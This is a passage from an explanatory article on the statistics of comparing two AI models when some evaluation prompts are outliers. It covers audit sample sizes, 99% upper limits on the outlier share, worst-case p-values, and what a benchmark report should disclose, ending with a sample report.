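An audit that only measures the share is less useful because it leaves the outliers in place, and the analyst has to plan for its upper limit on the share rather than the true share. The next table assumes the audit finds exactly 2% of prompts to be outliers and that A's true win rate is 55%. The test uses a level of 0.04 to leave room for the added 0.01.

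| Prompts audited | Outliers found | 99% upper limit | Prompts needed in the evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 4 | 5.7% | impossible |
| 500 | 10 | 4.0% | 26,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.3% | 7,000 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 2.9% | 4,200 |

Auditing 1,000 prompts instead of 500 saves about 19,000 ratings. Auditing another 1,000 saves only 2,800 more, which is still a good bargain if an audit costs about as much as a rating. (An audit of 200 was enough for A's 560 wins because that result was stronger than this plan requires. The plan has to succeed 80% of the time even if outliers hide part of a 55% win rate.)

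A team that doesn't know its share of outliers can start with a small pilot audit. If the pilot finds none in 100 prompts, the 99% upper limit on the share is 4.5%, and a larger audit may bring it down far enough. If the pilot finds 10, the team should repair the prompts before paying for any ratings. The final limit should then come from a fresh random sample of the repaired set, because the pilot sampled the prompts before they were repaired.

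### What to report

Readers can't judge a worst-case p-value without knowing the assumptions behind it. Stewart (2026) announced a series of reviews in *The Epoch Brief* in which Epoch grades the quality of benchmarks. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported there on eight more benchmarks. One was graded "Verified", three were graded "Flawed", and four lacked enough information for a verdict.

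Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leakage, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The recommendations in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* include a precise definition of what a benchmark measures, test items that represent real conditions, and statistical estimates of uncertainty. For a comparison like that of A and B, a report should give:

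- The target distribution, including the written rules for what counts as an outlying prompt.
- The contamination model, and whether ε is a share of prompts, ratings or raters.
- The p-value at several values of ε, including zero.
- The critical share ε*.
- The evidence for the assumed share, including how many items the reviewers inspected, how they chose them, what they knew about the outcomes, how many faults they found and how many they probably missed.

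Reporting several p-values lets readers apply their own view of how good the prompts are. Molinari describes the same practice in economics, where researchers start with what they can conclude from the data under minimal assumptions, then add assumptions and report how each one changes the conclusion. She also cites a 1950 warning by the economists Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl against choosing assumptions because they make a quantity possible to estimate. Settling on ε = 3% after learning that the critical share is 3.4% would be a similar mistake.

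A report on A and B might read as follows:

The target population is the coding questions that customers will send next year, rated by people who have read both answers. Model A won 560 of 1,000 independently drawn prompts. We assume mixture contamination, where ε is the share of prompts that are outliers. The one-sided worst-case p-value is 0.00008 with no outliers, 0.00086 with 2% and 0.014 with 5%, and the critical share is 6.7%. Reviewers who didn't know the outcomes inspected 200 randomly chosen prompts and found four outliers, which gives a 99% upper confidence limit of 5.7% on the share of outliers. At that limit the p-value is 0.035, including 0.01 for the chance that the limit is too low. This assumes that the reviewers missed no outliers. If they missed one in six outliers, the result is not significant at the 0.05 level. If rating errors could depend on which model won, the critical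 share would be 3.4%, and our audit could not rule out a share that high.
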